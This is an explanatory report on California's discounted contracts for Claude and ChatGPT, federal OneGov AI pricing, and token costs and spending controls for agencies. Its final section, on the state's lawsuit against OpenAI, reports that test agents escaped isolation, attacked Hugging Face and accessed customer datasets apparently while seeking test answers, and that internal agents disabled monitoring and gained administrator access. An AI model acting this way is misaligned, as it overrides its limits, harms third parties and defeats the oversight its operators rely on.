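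The Next Web reported that Given told Politico the federal label "just didn't come up" in California's negotiations with Anthropic. This is a little surprising, since the quarrel had prompted Newsom's March order for the state to review such labels itself. But the order covered only new labels, as AM 920 The Answer's *Newsom orders government to consider AI harm in contract rules* also reported. The Pentagon had already labeled Anthropic, so CDT could have completed the contract without a formal review.

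The Pentagon objected to Anthropic's limits on surveillance, but Newsom's order treated unlawful surveillance as a misuse that vendors should guard against, so those limits would probably have counted in Anthropic's favor in California. Katsas's concern is harder for California to dismiss, because any customer who uses a model on the vendor's computers depends on the vendor not to change it in unwelcome ways. Such a change would probably do little harm to a department that uses Claude to summarize memos, and the department could switch to another assistant. It would do more harm to an agency that had built a public service around Claude.

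### The models Anthropic withdrew in June

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The government cited national security. Maxwell reported that a select group of vetted US organizations and agencies had regained some access by the time of Newsom's announcement.

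Most other customers were still waiting. A department that ordered Claude on June 29 would probably have been limited to less capable models, which were good enough for much of the office work that SITeS covers. The government allowed both models back on July 1, so the withdrawal no longer limits what California agencies can buy.

The episode shows that an agency can lose access to a model overnight for reasons unrelated to its own conduct. Its contract with Anthropic should specify what happens in that case, such as whether the agency gets a refund or may cancel its seats. Neither the governor's office nor CDT has described such a clause. Departments that use Poppy have some protection because they can switch to another company's model without a new contract.

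### A governor and a California company

Anthropic is based in San Francisco, and both sides emphasized this in June. Newsom spoke of using technology "the California way", and Kate Jensen, an Anthropic executive, cited the company's "responsibility to our home state". Readers may reasonably ask whether the governor was doing a favor for a local company.

The reports published in June contain little direct criticism. Maxwell, StateScoop, Smart Cities Dive, PYMNTS and The Next Web do not quote anyone who opposed the agreement. The Next Web noted that Anthropic could point to California when selling to other governments. It also noted that Newsom, whom many expect to run for president in 2028, could present his state as adopting AI quickly but with safeguards, in contrast to the Trump administration.

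Simple favoritism is less likely because CDT's invitation to vendors was public and stayed open for more than three months, and OpenAI later got a contract too. Choosing a California company is not suspicious in itself, since Newsom's office counts 33 of the world's top 50 private AI companies in the state.

The state did not say in June how many companies had submitted proposals, how it had compared them, or why Anthropic's contract was ready first. CDT could answer much of this by publishing its evaluation of the proposals. Being first gave Anthropic five months to sign up departments and train their employees before OpenAI's contract was available, an advantage because people who have learned one assistant are often reluctant to switch.

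### State workers' jobs

In the announcement, Newsom addressed worries about jobs by saying that "AI should not replace the human work of government." CDT wrote that the technology would "support and not replace" public employees. StateScoop reported that agencies remain responsible for accuracy, transparency and privacy, and that the state would evaluate each use case by case. For low-risk uses, however, the department itself does the evaluation.

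The promise not to replace workers appears sincere, but it is vague. Officials have not described any rule against cutting positions, or any way for an employee to complain that a department has broken the promise. The promise also leaves room for jobs to disappear slowly. For example, if a licensing office had 20 clerks answering letters and Claude reduced the time each letter takes by 10%, the office could keep all 20 and answer the public faster. It could also leave two positions empty when clerks retire, and the state would then have two fewer jobs without having fired anyone.

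Departments have reasons to choose either faster service or fewer staff. Many have backlogs, and Newsom promised residents faster answers. But in 2025 he also ordered every agency to look for ways to become more efficient, and a department short of money will notice that it can manage with fewer people.

Newsom signed another executive order in May 2026, about jobs that AI may eliminate. His office says the order directs state agencies to build "a framework for responding to potential workforce disruption" so that workers are not left behind. PYMNTS adds that the preparations also cover communities and small businesses. In June, a week before the Anthropic announcement, the state launched a website that tracks AI-related job losses.

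These measures are meant for the whole economy. As Newsom's office describes it, the May order prepares the state to help people whose jobs AI disrupts, but does not prevent a department from leaving positions empty. The tracker could help check Newsom's promise if it counted state jobs separately, but it might still miss the two retired clerks, because nobody laid them off. A yearly count of filled and vacant positions in the departments that use Claude most would be more informative.

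State employee unions do not appear to have commented publicly on the agreement. None of the five June reports quotes a union, and neither the governor's office nor CDT mentioned consulting one. The unions' silence doesn't mean they approve. The agreement did not require any department to buy Claude, so a dispute is more likely to begin when a department changes how its employees work. A union with a right to bargain over that change could ask for a written promise on staffing, which would protect its members better than a public statement.

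### The two agreements compared

Both California agreements offer 50% off, but the discounts apply to different charges. Anthropic halves the price per seat and has not announced what California pays for usage. OpenAI charges nothing per user and halves the usage charge. Faisal overlooks this difference in writing that OpenAI's terms mirror Anthropic's. ChatGPT is likely to be cheaper for a department with many occasional users. For a small team that works with an assistant all day, which is cheaper depends mostly on usage prices, so the department would need quotes from both companies.

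Anthropic's offer includes more help than OpenAI's, and a small agency without technical staff may value that more than a lower price. Anthropic's California discount is also larger than the 40% it offers governments nationally, according to Constantin. OpenAI gives California the same discount as everyone else.

| Term | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Date announced | June 29, 2026 | December 4, 2026 |
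| Charge per user | 50% off the seat price | No platform fee |
| Usage charge | Not announced | 50% off |
| Minimum purchase | Not announced | No minimum number of seats or spending |
| Training and help | Free training, technical assistance and workflow advice | Informational webinar on December 10; no free training reported |
| Products | Claude; not announced whether Claude Code, Claude Security or the API is included | ChatGPT Enterprise; also the API, according to Faisal |
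| Local governments | Same offer as state agencies | Same offer as state agencies |
| Duration | Not announced | Not announced |

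## The federal discount program OneGov

OpenAI's prices for California are the same as those it agreed to nearly three months earlier with the US General Services Administration (GSA), the federal government's central purchasing agency. That agreement is part of OneGov, a program in which GSA negotiates discounts with technology companies for the whole federal government. GSA created OneGov after President Trump ordered agencies in March 2025 to consolidate their purchasing. Until then, agencies often negotiated separately for the same software and paid different prices. *OneGov IT*, the program's portal, puts federal spending on information technology at more than $100 billion a year, which gives GSA considerable bargaining power.

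OneGov works much like California's SITeS contracts, but agencies usually order through a reseller on GSA's Multiple Award Schedule, a large catalog of federal contracts. Agencies still have to follow the normal ordering rules, including getting quotes.

### The near-free offers

On August 6, 2025, GSA (2025) announced that any federal agency could get ChatGPT Enterprise for a year for $1, regardless of how many people worked there. OpenAI also offered training and 60 days of unlimited use of its advanced models. Six days later, Anthropic offered Claude for $1 to Congress and the courts as well as the executive branch.

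Other companies charged less. Google charged 47 cents per agency for Gemini for Government, xAI charged 42 cents for its assistant Grok, and the AI search company Perplexity charged 25 cents. Microsoft gave agencies its Copilot assistant free for the first year and discounted other software, such as 70% off an upgrade from one edition of Microsoft 365 to a higher one. California could not use the $1 offers, which were only for the federal government.

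Sources disagree about whether Anthropic offered Claude for $1 per agency or $1 per user. GSA (2025) announced "Access for $1 Per Agency" for up to a year. But Will (2026), in *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month*, cited GSA's website for a price of $1 per user. Cesario, Leffler and Wang, in *Beyond the $1 AI era*, a blog post from the software company Datadog, likewise described a GSA portal that listed Claude at $1 per seat and ChatGPT at $1 per agency.

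The announcement is the best evidence for the original terms, so the offer most likely began at $1 per agency. The later listings could be a mistake, since GSA's portal also listed ChatGPT at "$1 per user" in May 2026, contradicting GSA's own announcement. Or Anthropic might have changed its terms, since the portal did not list Claude that month, when the company was fighting the Pentagon in court. An agency with 10,000 employees would pay $1 a year under the first reading and $10,000 under the second. Both are far below OpenAI's standard platform fee for that many people, which would be $1.8 million.

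### Half price and 40% off

GSA (2026) announced OpenAI's new terms on September 10, 2026, 20 days before the $1 offer ended. From October 1, 2026 to December 31, 2028, federal agencies get the same offer as state, local and tribal governments: no platform fee, half-price usage and no minimum order. OpenAI said that more than a million government employees already had access to ChatGPT under its existing agreements, and that the new agreement made about 23 million eligible.

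Bot Mutiny's *GSA OneGov Agreement With OpenAI* (2026) describes more terms from GSA's website. OpenAI must give GSA data on how much agencies use ChatGPT and how much they save, and the two will review progress after a year. GSA also obtained "most-favored pricing protections". Neither GSA's announcement nor its summary of the agreement gives the price per token or the list price that the 50% discount applies to.

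Anthropic extended its $1 offer by a month, to October 31. On October 27 it announced a 40% discount. The discount will last until January 31, 2029, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic gives US governments 40% off Claude in a new GSA deal*. It covers Claude Enterprise, the API and Claude for Government, a version for sensitive but unclassified federal work. Every level of government can buy on these terms, again with no minimum.

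It is less clear whether Anthropic takes 40% off the price of a seat. Anthropic says in *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026) that the discount applies "across every product surface", which seems to include seats. GSA calls it a discount on tokens, including in the price list in *Buy SI* ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", GSA's current term for AI), and so does Wilkinson (2026) in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*. Anthropic also says governments can pay for the usage they consume, which may mean it no longer charges them for seats, but it has not said so outright.

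The other companies have not yet followed. The Gemini page of the reseller Carahsoft, *Transform Agency Operations with Google Gemini for Government through GSA OneGov*, originally listed September 30, 2026 as the end date for the 47-cent price. By late October the end date was November 15, and GSA now lists February 2027.

| Product | Introductory federal price | GSA's listing on November 25, 2026 | Open to California agencies |
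|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Enterprise | $1 per agency | 50% off tokens until December 2028 | Yes |
| Claude | $1 per agency, later listed as $1 per user | 40% off tokens until January 2029 | Yes |
| Gemini for Government | $0.47 per agency | Same price until February 2027 | No |
| Grok | $0.42 per agency | Same price until March 2027 | No |
| Perplexity | $0.25 per agency | Same price until March 2027 | No |
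| Microsoft Copilot | Free for the first year | No separate listing | No state offer listed |

GSA has not announced what agencies will pay for Copilot after their free year. Microsoft offered it as part of a larger package of office and cloud software, so agencies may find it hard to separate Copilot's cost from the rest of their bill.

### What California's OpenAI agreement adds

None of the price terms OpenAI has announced for California is better than the national terms, which the state's agencies could already use from October 1.

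The federal pricing protections may be one reason. A most-favored clause usually requires a seller to give one customer any lower price it gives a comparable customer. If states count as comparable under OpenAI's clause, a 60% discount for California could have forced the company to offer 60% to the entire federal government. GSA's summary does not specify which customers the clause covers. California might still have a better unannounced term, such as a longer discount or a cap on the list price.

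The main benefit of the SITeS contract is that it makes ChatGPT easier for California departments to buy. Under the national offer, a government can order from OpenAI directly, from a reseller or through a cloud marketplace, but a California department also has to satisfy the state's purchasing rules. The contract lets a department skip the regular procurement process when it wants ChatGPT for low-risk office work.

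Cities and counties gain less because they never needed CDT's approval. Some could already buy these products through GSA's schedule, the federal catalog. The trade publication FedScoop reported that state and local governments had access to the products when GSA added them in August 2025. The state contract is more useful to a city whose purchasing rules favor state contracts, or whose lawyers don't want to review a federal one.

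State contract terms could matter more than the simpler paperwork. The national agreement includes data protection conditions that GSA wrote for federal agencies, but California agencies have to comply with the state's public records law and data breach rules. CDT could negotiate suitable terms once for everybody.

A separate contract also makes California less dependent on federal decisions. If GSA changed or ended its OpenAI agreement after the one-year review, California agencies could keep ordering under the state contract, unless OpenAI has tied the state's discount to the federal one. Claude was missing from GSA's portal in May, which shows why a state might want this protection, though GSA did not explain there why it was missing.

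### Anthropic's 50% against its 40%

California gained more from its agreement with Anthropic in June. At the time, only federal agencies could get OneGov's price for Claude, so the agreement's 50% discount on seats was much better than anything GSA could offer a California city. Since October 27, a California city has also been able to get the national 40% discount, which may save it more money despite being smaller.

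Which contract is cheaper depends on how much of the bill is for usage. Suppose California's contract takes 50% off seats and nothing off usage, since the governor's office announced no other discount. If the national offer takes 40% off both, California's contract is cheaper only when usage makes up less than a fifth of the full-price bill. If the national offer takes 40% off usage alone, California's contract is cheaper when usage makes up less than about 56% of the full-price bill. If Anthropic no longer charges governments for seats under the national offer, that offer is always cheaper.

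If California's contract also halves usage charges, it saves more than a national discount of 40% on both charges, however a department's spending is split between them. The national offer has a definite advantage for programmers because it explicitly covers the API, which California has not said its contract includes. A department that expects heavy use should get a quote under each agreement.

### The case against the $1 offers

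A $1 price can be a bad deal if it leads an agency to rely on a product before anyone knows what it will cost. Within days of the first offers, Ask Sage, a small Virginia company that sells AI tools to government, made a similar argument. It said the agreements got around federal purchasing rules, lacked required security authorizations and misled agencies about the real costs, according to Washington Technology's *Protest hits GSA’s $1-a-year agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic* (2025). Washington Technology's *Ask Sage protests a third OneGov AI agreement* (2025) reported that the company then protested Google's 47-cent offer on much the same grounds.

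The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which hears protests over federal contracts, dismissed the OpenAI case in December 2025 without deciding whether Ask Sage was right. GAO explained in *Ask Sage, Inc* (2025) that GSA had changed a price in an existing contract, not awarded a new one, and that GAO generally does not review such changes. The contract was with Carahsoft, a reseller that carries products from more than 300 companies. Ask Sage also sold its own tools through Carahsoft, so it was a supplier under the contract, not a competing bidder with a right to challenge the contract's scope. GAO dismissed the protest against Anthropic's offer the same day, for the same reasons.

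Jessica Tillipman, who teaches government procurement law at George Washington University, worries more about habits than about technical barriers to switching. Employees save projects in an assistant, learn which instructions work and build routines around it, and most would rather not do this again with another product. In FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026), Tillipman says of losing a Claude account full of projects, "I would weep." Managers also have a security reason to keep a popular tool. In a Thomson Reuters study that FedScoop cites, 27% of government professionals said they used AI tools their organization had not approved, and canceling an official assistant may push more staff to do so.

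Tillipman pointed out that the federal purchasing rules include a warning about below-cost entry prices, because the buyer can lose bargaining power once it depends on the seller. Tillipman advised agencies to act before the cheap offers ended, by negotiating later prices and making sure they could leave.

### GSA's reply

GSA responds that agencies needed a chance to try these tools. Laura Stanton, who runs the GSA division in charge of federal contracts, said agencies wanted to test new technology "before committing to a lengthy acquisition", and called paying by usage "the next logical step". She also invited more AI companies to join OneGov, to widen agencies' choice and increase competition. On its portal, GSA says the program does not create lock-in because agencies still choose their products and follow competitive ordering rules.

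A cheap trial is useful in principle because an agency can learn what its employees use an assistant for before it pays much. GSA's own buying advice is to "start with a small user group", but the federal trial was very large. In May 2026, a GSA official counted more than 120 orders that had made AI tools available to about 3.4 million people, an average of roughly 28,000 per order. The trial was also a poor guide to future bills, because employees whose agency had paid a flat $1 had no reason to use the assistant sparingly.

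In September, GSA also credited OneGov's AI agreements with about $1.4 billion in savings, and by late October it had raised the figure to about $1.6 billion. It has not explained how it calculated either figure. The September figure is about $400 for each of the 3.5 million employees with access. If GSA compared the $1 price with the list price, it counted savings on accounts that agencies would never have bought at full price, including some that employees may never have opened.

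### What happened when the offers ended

If agencies had become dependent, the companies should have been able to raise prices sharply and keep their customers. They raised prices sharply, from $1 a year to a charge for every token. In December 2025, Greg Barbaccia, then the federal chief information officer, had predicted an increase, saying "I don't think it's going to be $1." He also expected vendors to show agencies what their usage cost and to set prices transparently. The new prices are based on usage, but GSA has published only the size of the discounts. Wilkinson reports that the research firm Gartner finds such bills hard to predict, partly because vendors don't make clear how they count and charge for tokens.

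The new terms are still more generous than one would expect if the companies were sure that their customers couldn't leave. OpenAI and Anthropic kept large discounts and required no minimum spending, so an agency can stop using either product without owing anything more. Federal agencies can also use Gemini for 47 cents until February. A price increase also doesn't always mean that a vendor is exploiting its position. Will (2026) reported in *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says* that GSA began charging agencies for USAi, its own AI platform, at about the same time. GSA has no rivals to drive out, so it more likely began charging to cover the cost of computing.

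The timing supports Tillipman's side. Agencies had 20 days to consider OpenAI's new prices, but only four to consider Anthropic's. In August, the reseller's OpenAI page still described renewal prices based on the number of users, but OpenAI ended up charging on a different basis. No large agency could choose, test and approve a replacement in four days, so most of Anthropic's customers had to accept the new price for the time being or go without.

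Nobody appears to have published a count of the agencies that stayed, left or cut back, which would be better evidence. Bot Mutiny found no data on orders under the new OpenAI agreement by the end of October. Constantin reports that the Department of Health and Human Services planned in October to buy Claude through a sole-source contract, without competing bids. The department may depend on Claude, or it may think Claude is best for the work. GSA will receive usage data from OpenAI and, when it reviews the agreement next year, could publish a count of the agencies that continued.

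Other large companies could still compete, and several matched or undercut OpenAI. Small companies had a harder time, because few can afford to give their product to the whole federal government for a year. Stanton's invitation to new vendors does little for those that can't. The return to higher prices may help more, since a small firm can compete more easily with a half-price product than with one that costs $1.

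California agencies never had the $1 prices, so they will pay more than a token amount from the first month and can limit usage before many employees rely on the tool. But they too face an increase when the discount ends, because OpenAI's usage charge would double from half price to full price and the $15 monthly fee could return. CDT could limit this risk by getting renewal prices in writing. Poppy is also a partial alternative for state departments.

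## What the discounts are worth to an agency

An agency normally pays OpenAI a monthly platform fee of $15 per user, plus the list price of the models it uses. For N users and U dollars of monthly usage at list price, the bill is 15N + U. The California agreement waives the fee and halves the price of usage, so the agency pays 0.5U and saves 15N + 0.5U. The saving is always more than half the standard bill, but it gets closer to half as usage grows and the fee becomes a smaller share of the total.

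The table shows what the discounts would be worth to an agency with 1,000 employees. The usage figures are assumptions, because nobody has published how much California employees use the tools.

| Assumed usage per employee per month, at list price | Standard monthly bill | California monthly bill | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $25,000 | $5,000 | 80% |
| $60 | $75,000 | $30,000 | 60% |
| $200 | $215,000 | $100,000 | 53% |

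These percentages overstate the savings if many accounts go unused. Suppose only 400 of the 1,000 employees use ChatGPT, and they account for the whole $10,000 of usage in the first row. At standard prices, a careful manager would have bought only 400 accounts and paid $16,000, so the real saving is 69%.

The formula also assumes that OpenAI halves every usage charge. OpenAI's *A new offer for US government organizations* applies the national discount to "eligible first-party usage", which probably excludes OpenAI models that an agency buys through another company's cloud. GSA described it as a discount on token-based usage, but some of OpenAI's charges aren't based on tokens. A voice conversation costs 5 cents a minute on top of the tokens, and a web search costs a cent. An agency should ask whether the discount covers those charges too.

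### The price of a summary and the price of an agent

Vendors charge separately for input, the text sent to a model, and output, the text it generates. In late November 2026, OpenAI charged ChatGPT Enterprise customers $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for GPT-6.2 Sol, one of its models for ordinary chat. Anthropic bills Claude Enterprise customers at its API rates.

Anthropic's *Pricing* gives a rule of thumb that a token is about three quarters of an English word. At that rate, a 50-page report with 500 words per page is about 33,000 tokens, and a 750-word summary is about 1,000. On GPT-6.2 Sol, reading the report costs 6.6 cents and writing the summary costs 1 cent. California would pay just under 4 cents for both.

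| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | One summary at list price |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 | $10 | 7.6 cents |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 | $40 | 30.4 cents |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $1 | $5 | 3.8 cents |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 | $10 | 7.6 cents |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 | $20 | 15.2 cents |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $40 | 30.4 cents |

A model that reasons at length before it answers will cost more, because reasoning also uses output tokens. Another 5,000 tokens of reasoning would add 5 cents to the cost of the GPT-6.2 Sol summary. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models may also split the same text into different numbers of tokens.

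At 7.6 cents each, $10 a month buys about 130 summaries, or six every working day. An employee would need to request about 36 a day to use $60. If usage averaged $60, some employees would probably be doing something much more expensive than summarizing reports, such as running AI agents.

An agent carries out a task in many steps, such as searching for documents, opening them and comparing figures. The model does not remember earlier steps, so the software resends the whole conversation with each new step. Oz explains in *How to Cut Claude Token Costs* that the model processes the same material ten times in a ten-step task, and that the cost grows roughly with the square of the session's length.

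Suppose an agent checks the figures in the 50-page report against other sources in 40 steps. It starts with the report's 33,000 tokens, and each step adds 3,000 more, 500 of which the model generates. The conversation is 150,000 tokens long by the last step, but the model processes all of it again at each step, for a total of about 3.7 million tokens. At the full input price, the task costs about $7.50, or 100 times as much as the summary.

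Caching reduces this cost a lot. OpenAI charges only 10 cents per million tokens for text that GPT-6.2 Sol has recently processed and processes again. If caching worked perfectly, the task would cost about 85 cents on Sol, 11 times as much as the summary, and $3.40 on GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic gives an example with a similar cost, a one-hour coding session on Claude Opus 5 that costs about 70 cents, or 53 cents with caching.

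A manager can't multiply such figures by the number of tasks to get a reliable total. The consulting firm McKinsey warns that the same task can use very different numbers of tokens each time it is run. If the agent needed 80 steps instead of 40, the model would read more than three times as many tokens.

### ChatGPT and Claude for light and heavy users

Claude Enterprise has a list price of $20 per seat per month, according to the software company Runbear and Licenseware's *Anthropic Split the Enterprise Seat From the Meter*. California's half-price contract should bring that down to $10. Anthropic's *How am I billed for my Enterprise plan?* says the seat fee doesn't include usage. The contract's usage price hasn't been announced, so the ranges below for that contract run from half-price to full-price usage.

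| Monthly cost per employee | Light user ($10 of usage at list price) | Heavy user ($60 of usage at list price) |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, California agreement | $5 | $30 |
| Claude, California agreement | $15 to $20 | $40 to $70 |
| Claude, national offer | $6 to $26 | $36 to $56 |

The range for the national offer, which takes 40% off usage, is wide because its seat price is unclear.

ChatGPT is cheaper in every case if employees' use of each assistant would cost the same at list price. That is a reasonable assumption for GPT-6.2 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, which cost the same per token. But Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* recommends starting with Opus 5.5 for most everyday work, and Opus costs twice as much per token. A light user who switched from Sonnet to Opus would cost $20 to $30 a month under California's contract.

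Under the California agreements, Claude costs more than ChatGPT for the light user, because the half-price seat alone costs more than the whole ChatGPT bill. Claude could cost less for the heavy user if it did the same work with a third fewer tokens, assuming California pays half price for usage, or two thirds fewer if the state pays full price. An agency could test this by giving both assistants the same real tasks and comparing the bills as well as the answers. Quality may matter more than price for heavy users, since a difference of $10 to $40 a month is worth at most about an hour of an employee's time.

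A seat minimum could also raise the price per person for small offices using Claude. Anthropic's *What is the Enterprise plan?* lists a minimum of 20 seats for online purchases and 50 for purchases through its sales team. If California's contract keeps the lower minimum, an office of five would pay $200 a month for 20 half-price seats, or $40 per person before usage charges. In *Anthropic shifts enterprise billing to token-based pricing*, Tarre (2026) also reported that Anthropic had begun requiring enterprise customers to commit to a monthly spending amount. CDT may have negotiated an exemption from both requirements, but it has not announced one.

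ChatGPT is also cheaper than an $8 Poppy subscription for any employee whose monthly use would cost less than $16 at list price. Above that, Poppy is cheaper as long as the employee stays within the processing included in the subscription.

### Half price is not a ceiling

A discount lowers the price of each token but does not limit how many tokens employees use. If each of the 1,000 employees in the first example went from $10 of usage to $60, the agency's monthly bill would rise from $5,000 to $30,000. That is more than the $25,000 it would have paid at the start without a discount.

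Employees can also raise the bill by choosing a more expensive model. GPT-6.2 Astra costs four times as much per token as GPT-6.2 Sol, and OpenAI doubles the price of both in a faster mode. The default model for ChatGPT inside Word and Excel is GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model that costs twice as much as GPT-6.2 Sol. OpenAI also charges 10% extra in environments that meet the federal government's FedRAMP security standard, so an agency that needs such an environment pays 55% of the basic list price instead of 50%. Anthropic adds the same 10% for keeping processing in the United States.

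List prices can change too, although recent changes to token prices have mostly helped customers. GPT-6.2 Astra costs a fifth less than GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic made the same cut between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2. OpenAI also cut the price of a research model, GPT-6 Rosalind Research, from $15 per million input tokens at the end of October to $10 a month later, but it called the lower price promotional and promised it only until December 31.

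In April 2026, Anthropic charged $10 a month for a Claude seat with chat only and $20 for one that included its programming tool, Claude Code, Tarre reported. It has since replaced both with a single $20 seat, which doubled the price for customers who only want chat. For those users, California's 50% discount brings the price back to the $10 an ordinary business paid in April. Anthropic reserves the right to change its prices and plans.

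### Companies that overspent in 2026

Many businesses have already had trouble with usage charges. Hale (2026), in *Most businesses say they've been caught out by unexpected high AI bills*, reported a survey in which 82% had received unexpected or unplanned bills. In McKinsey's *Burning through the AI budget*, 93% of respondents had exceeded their AI budgets. The Decoder's *Most companies are flying blind on AI spending* reported a KPMG survey in which only 26% of companies could fully see their AI spending, while 22% could not see it or found out when the bill came.

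In the best-known case, Uber reportedly used up its entire 2026 budget for AI coding in four months, mostly on Claude Code (Fortune, 2026). It then limited each employee to $1,500 a month. *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending* (Landymore, 2026) also describes a business where one employee spent more than $150,000 in a month.

Government offices face less risk than these cases suggest. The biggest bills came from programmers, often at technology companies that wanted them to use as much AI as possible. Amazon ranked employees by the number of tokens they used. A planning department that uses AI to draft letters will not spend that much. The surveys also warrant some caution, because consulting firms such as McKinsey and KPMG sell advice on controlling costs, and the number of exceeded budgets doesn't show how far over they went.

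IDC (2026), a market research company, surveyed organizations in the Middle East, Türkiye and Africa and found that 61% had spent more than they budgeted for AI in the cloud in 2025, but 83% of the overruns were under 15%. For an agency with a $30,000 monthly budget, a 15% overrun would be $4,500, which it could absorb more easily than Uber could absorb losing eight months of its budget.

A few heavy users could still greatly increase the bill at an agency with its own programmers. Suppose 950 employees each use $10 worth a month at list price, and 50 programmers each use $1,500 worth, which is Uber's limit. Even at half price, the agency would owe $42,250 a month, and 89% of that would come from the programmers, who make up 5% of the staff.

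### Limits an agency can set

OpenAI promised usage estimates in September but has not published one for a typical government employee. According to a document published by WBUR (2026), Massachusetts asked OpenAI how much a typical policy analyst would use in a year and whether the company would sell advanced features for a fixed monthly fee. California agencies could ask the same questions before they order.

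The spending controls are more concrete. In June 2026, OpenAI added tools that let administrators see usage by person, product and model (*New usage analytics and updated spend controls for enterprises*). Administrators can set a default monthly limit, different limits for groups such as programmers, and exceptions for individuals. An employee who reaches the limit can ask for more and explain why, and an administrator can raise it for one month or permanently.

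OpenAI's *Manage usage limits and overages in ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu* also describes a monthly budget for a whole organization. Agencies need one in addition to individual limits, because 1,000 employees with a limit of $20 each could still spend $20,000 in a month. An agency that can afford only $8,000 has to set that amount as its overall budget, since OpenAI applies no overall cap otherwise. Alerts warn administrators about spending but don't stop it.

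These controls have gaps. A task already under way can run slightly over an employee's limit, and usage reports can lag behind actual use. More importantly, the overall budget doesn't cover the API, so an agency whose programmers connect ChatGPT's models to their own software needs a separate limit for the API. OpenAI doesn't offer the overall budget on its education and health care plans.

A strict budget can also interrupt work. If an agency reaches its cap on the 20th of the month, employees may lose features they depend on until the budget resets or someone raises it. Anthropic's controls involve the same tradeoff. Customers who buy Claude online pay for usage in advance, and everyone loses access when the credit runs out. Customers billed monthly don't have this automatic stop, but they can set limits for the organization and for each person.

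An agency could avoid much of the guesswork by opening accounts for 50 employees from different offices, each with a modest limit, and reviewing a month or two of bills before adding more. It would be better to choose the 50 at random, because volunteers would probably use the assistant more than their colleagues. The agency should test agents separately, because it would learn little about their cost from a month of summaries and letters.

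## California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed a civil suit against OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16, 2026, 18 days before the company announced its agreement with the state. He accuses OpenAI of misleading its customers and the public about how safely it develops AI.

The suit arose from a July incident in which experimental AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), and Hugging Face found that they had accessed five customer datasets, apparently while looking for the test answers.

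### Deception and public nuisance

The defendants are OpenAI Group PBC, which runs the business, and the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. California Attorney General Bonta makes two claims against them in his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*.

One claim is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta argues that OpenAI promised close monitoring and secure test environments while breaking its own internal policies. An attorney general can win a deception claim under this law by showing that the company's statements were likely to mislead people, without proving that any particular customer believed them or lost money.

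The other claim is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning something that interferes with the rights of a whole community, such as a factory that pollutes the air. Bonta says the testing threatens any computer or network connected to the internet. California courts have applied nuisance law to dangerous products. In 2017, an appeals court largely upheld a judgment against companies that had promoted lead paint for homes while knowing it was hazardous. It is harder to predict how a court would treat a company's internal experiments, particularly if OpenAI can show that it has since fixed the problem.

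Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the practices, remove the danger, return money it obtained improperly, and give up any profits from the conduct. He also seeks civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026).

The total penalty depends on what the court counts as a violation. If it counted 80 incidents, each defendant would owe $200,000, a trivial amount for OpenAI. If it instead counted every customer who received a misleading assurance, and there were a million of them, each defendant could owe $2.5 billion. In 2022, for example, a California appeals court approved about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants, after the trial judge had counted hundreds of thousands of deceptive communications.

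### What OpenAI concedes and what it disputes

A defendant in California normally has 30 days after receiving a complaint to respond in court, so OpenAI's formal answer is probably not due yet. OpenAI has so far given its position in a technical report it published in August, before the suit, and in a statement by its spokesperson Drew Pusateri.

The two sides agree on much of what happened before the attack. Bonta alleges that for weeks OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that agents had escaped and were misusing other organizations' resources. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI had already acknowledged seeing models leave the test environment in late May and letting the test continue. Sabin (2026) also reported in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that the company failed to act on several warning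 signs.

Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and says OpenAI knew the models were dangerous. OpenAI says the agents' actions were an unintended byproduct of their attempts to solve the test. This dispute could be expensive for OpenAI, because a judge setting penalties under the Unfair Competition Law considers whether the misconduct was willful.

Bonta's second allegation is that OpenAI monitored the tests poorly. He says the company claims it learned that it had lost control only days later, when Hugging Face told it about the attack. A heading in the August report reads "OpenAI detected the unexpected model behavior and investigated", which fits Bonta's account only if the detection came after Hugging Face's warning. OpenAI admits it turned off certain safeguards so that the tests would show what the models could really do.

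Running the test this way is reasonable, since testers learn little about a model's ability if it refuses to attempt the task. But it leaves the isolated environment as one of the few remaining protections, and that environment failed in July. OpenAI says it is building more isolated test environments, further restricting internet access and adding monitoring. More monitoring may not be enough. Bonta notes that OpenAI reported in October that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

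According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, Xinhua reports. In the statement that reporters quoted, Pusateri did not explain the gap. He said OpenAI had created a framework for identifying and disclosing misbehavior by its models, which might narrow the gap in future.

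The totals don't show how serious the incidents were. An agent that broke into a hospital would count as a loss of control, but so might one that briefly opened a forbidden website. Bonta alleges that some incidents were serious, including attacks on foreign government databases of health information and an incident in which agents gained administrator access to critical OpenAI systems. OpenAI admits that agents compromised part of its research infrastructure in July. A list of all the incidents, with a sentence on what each agent did, would let the public judge how serious the others were.

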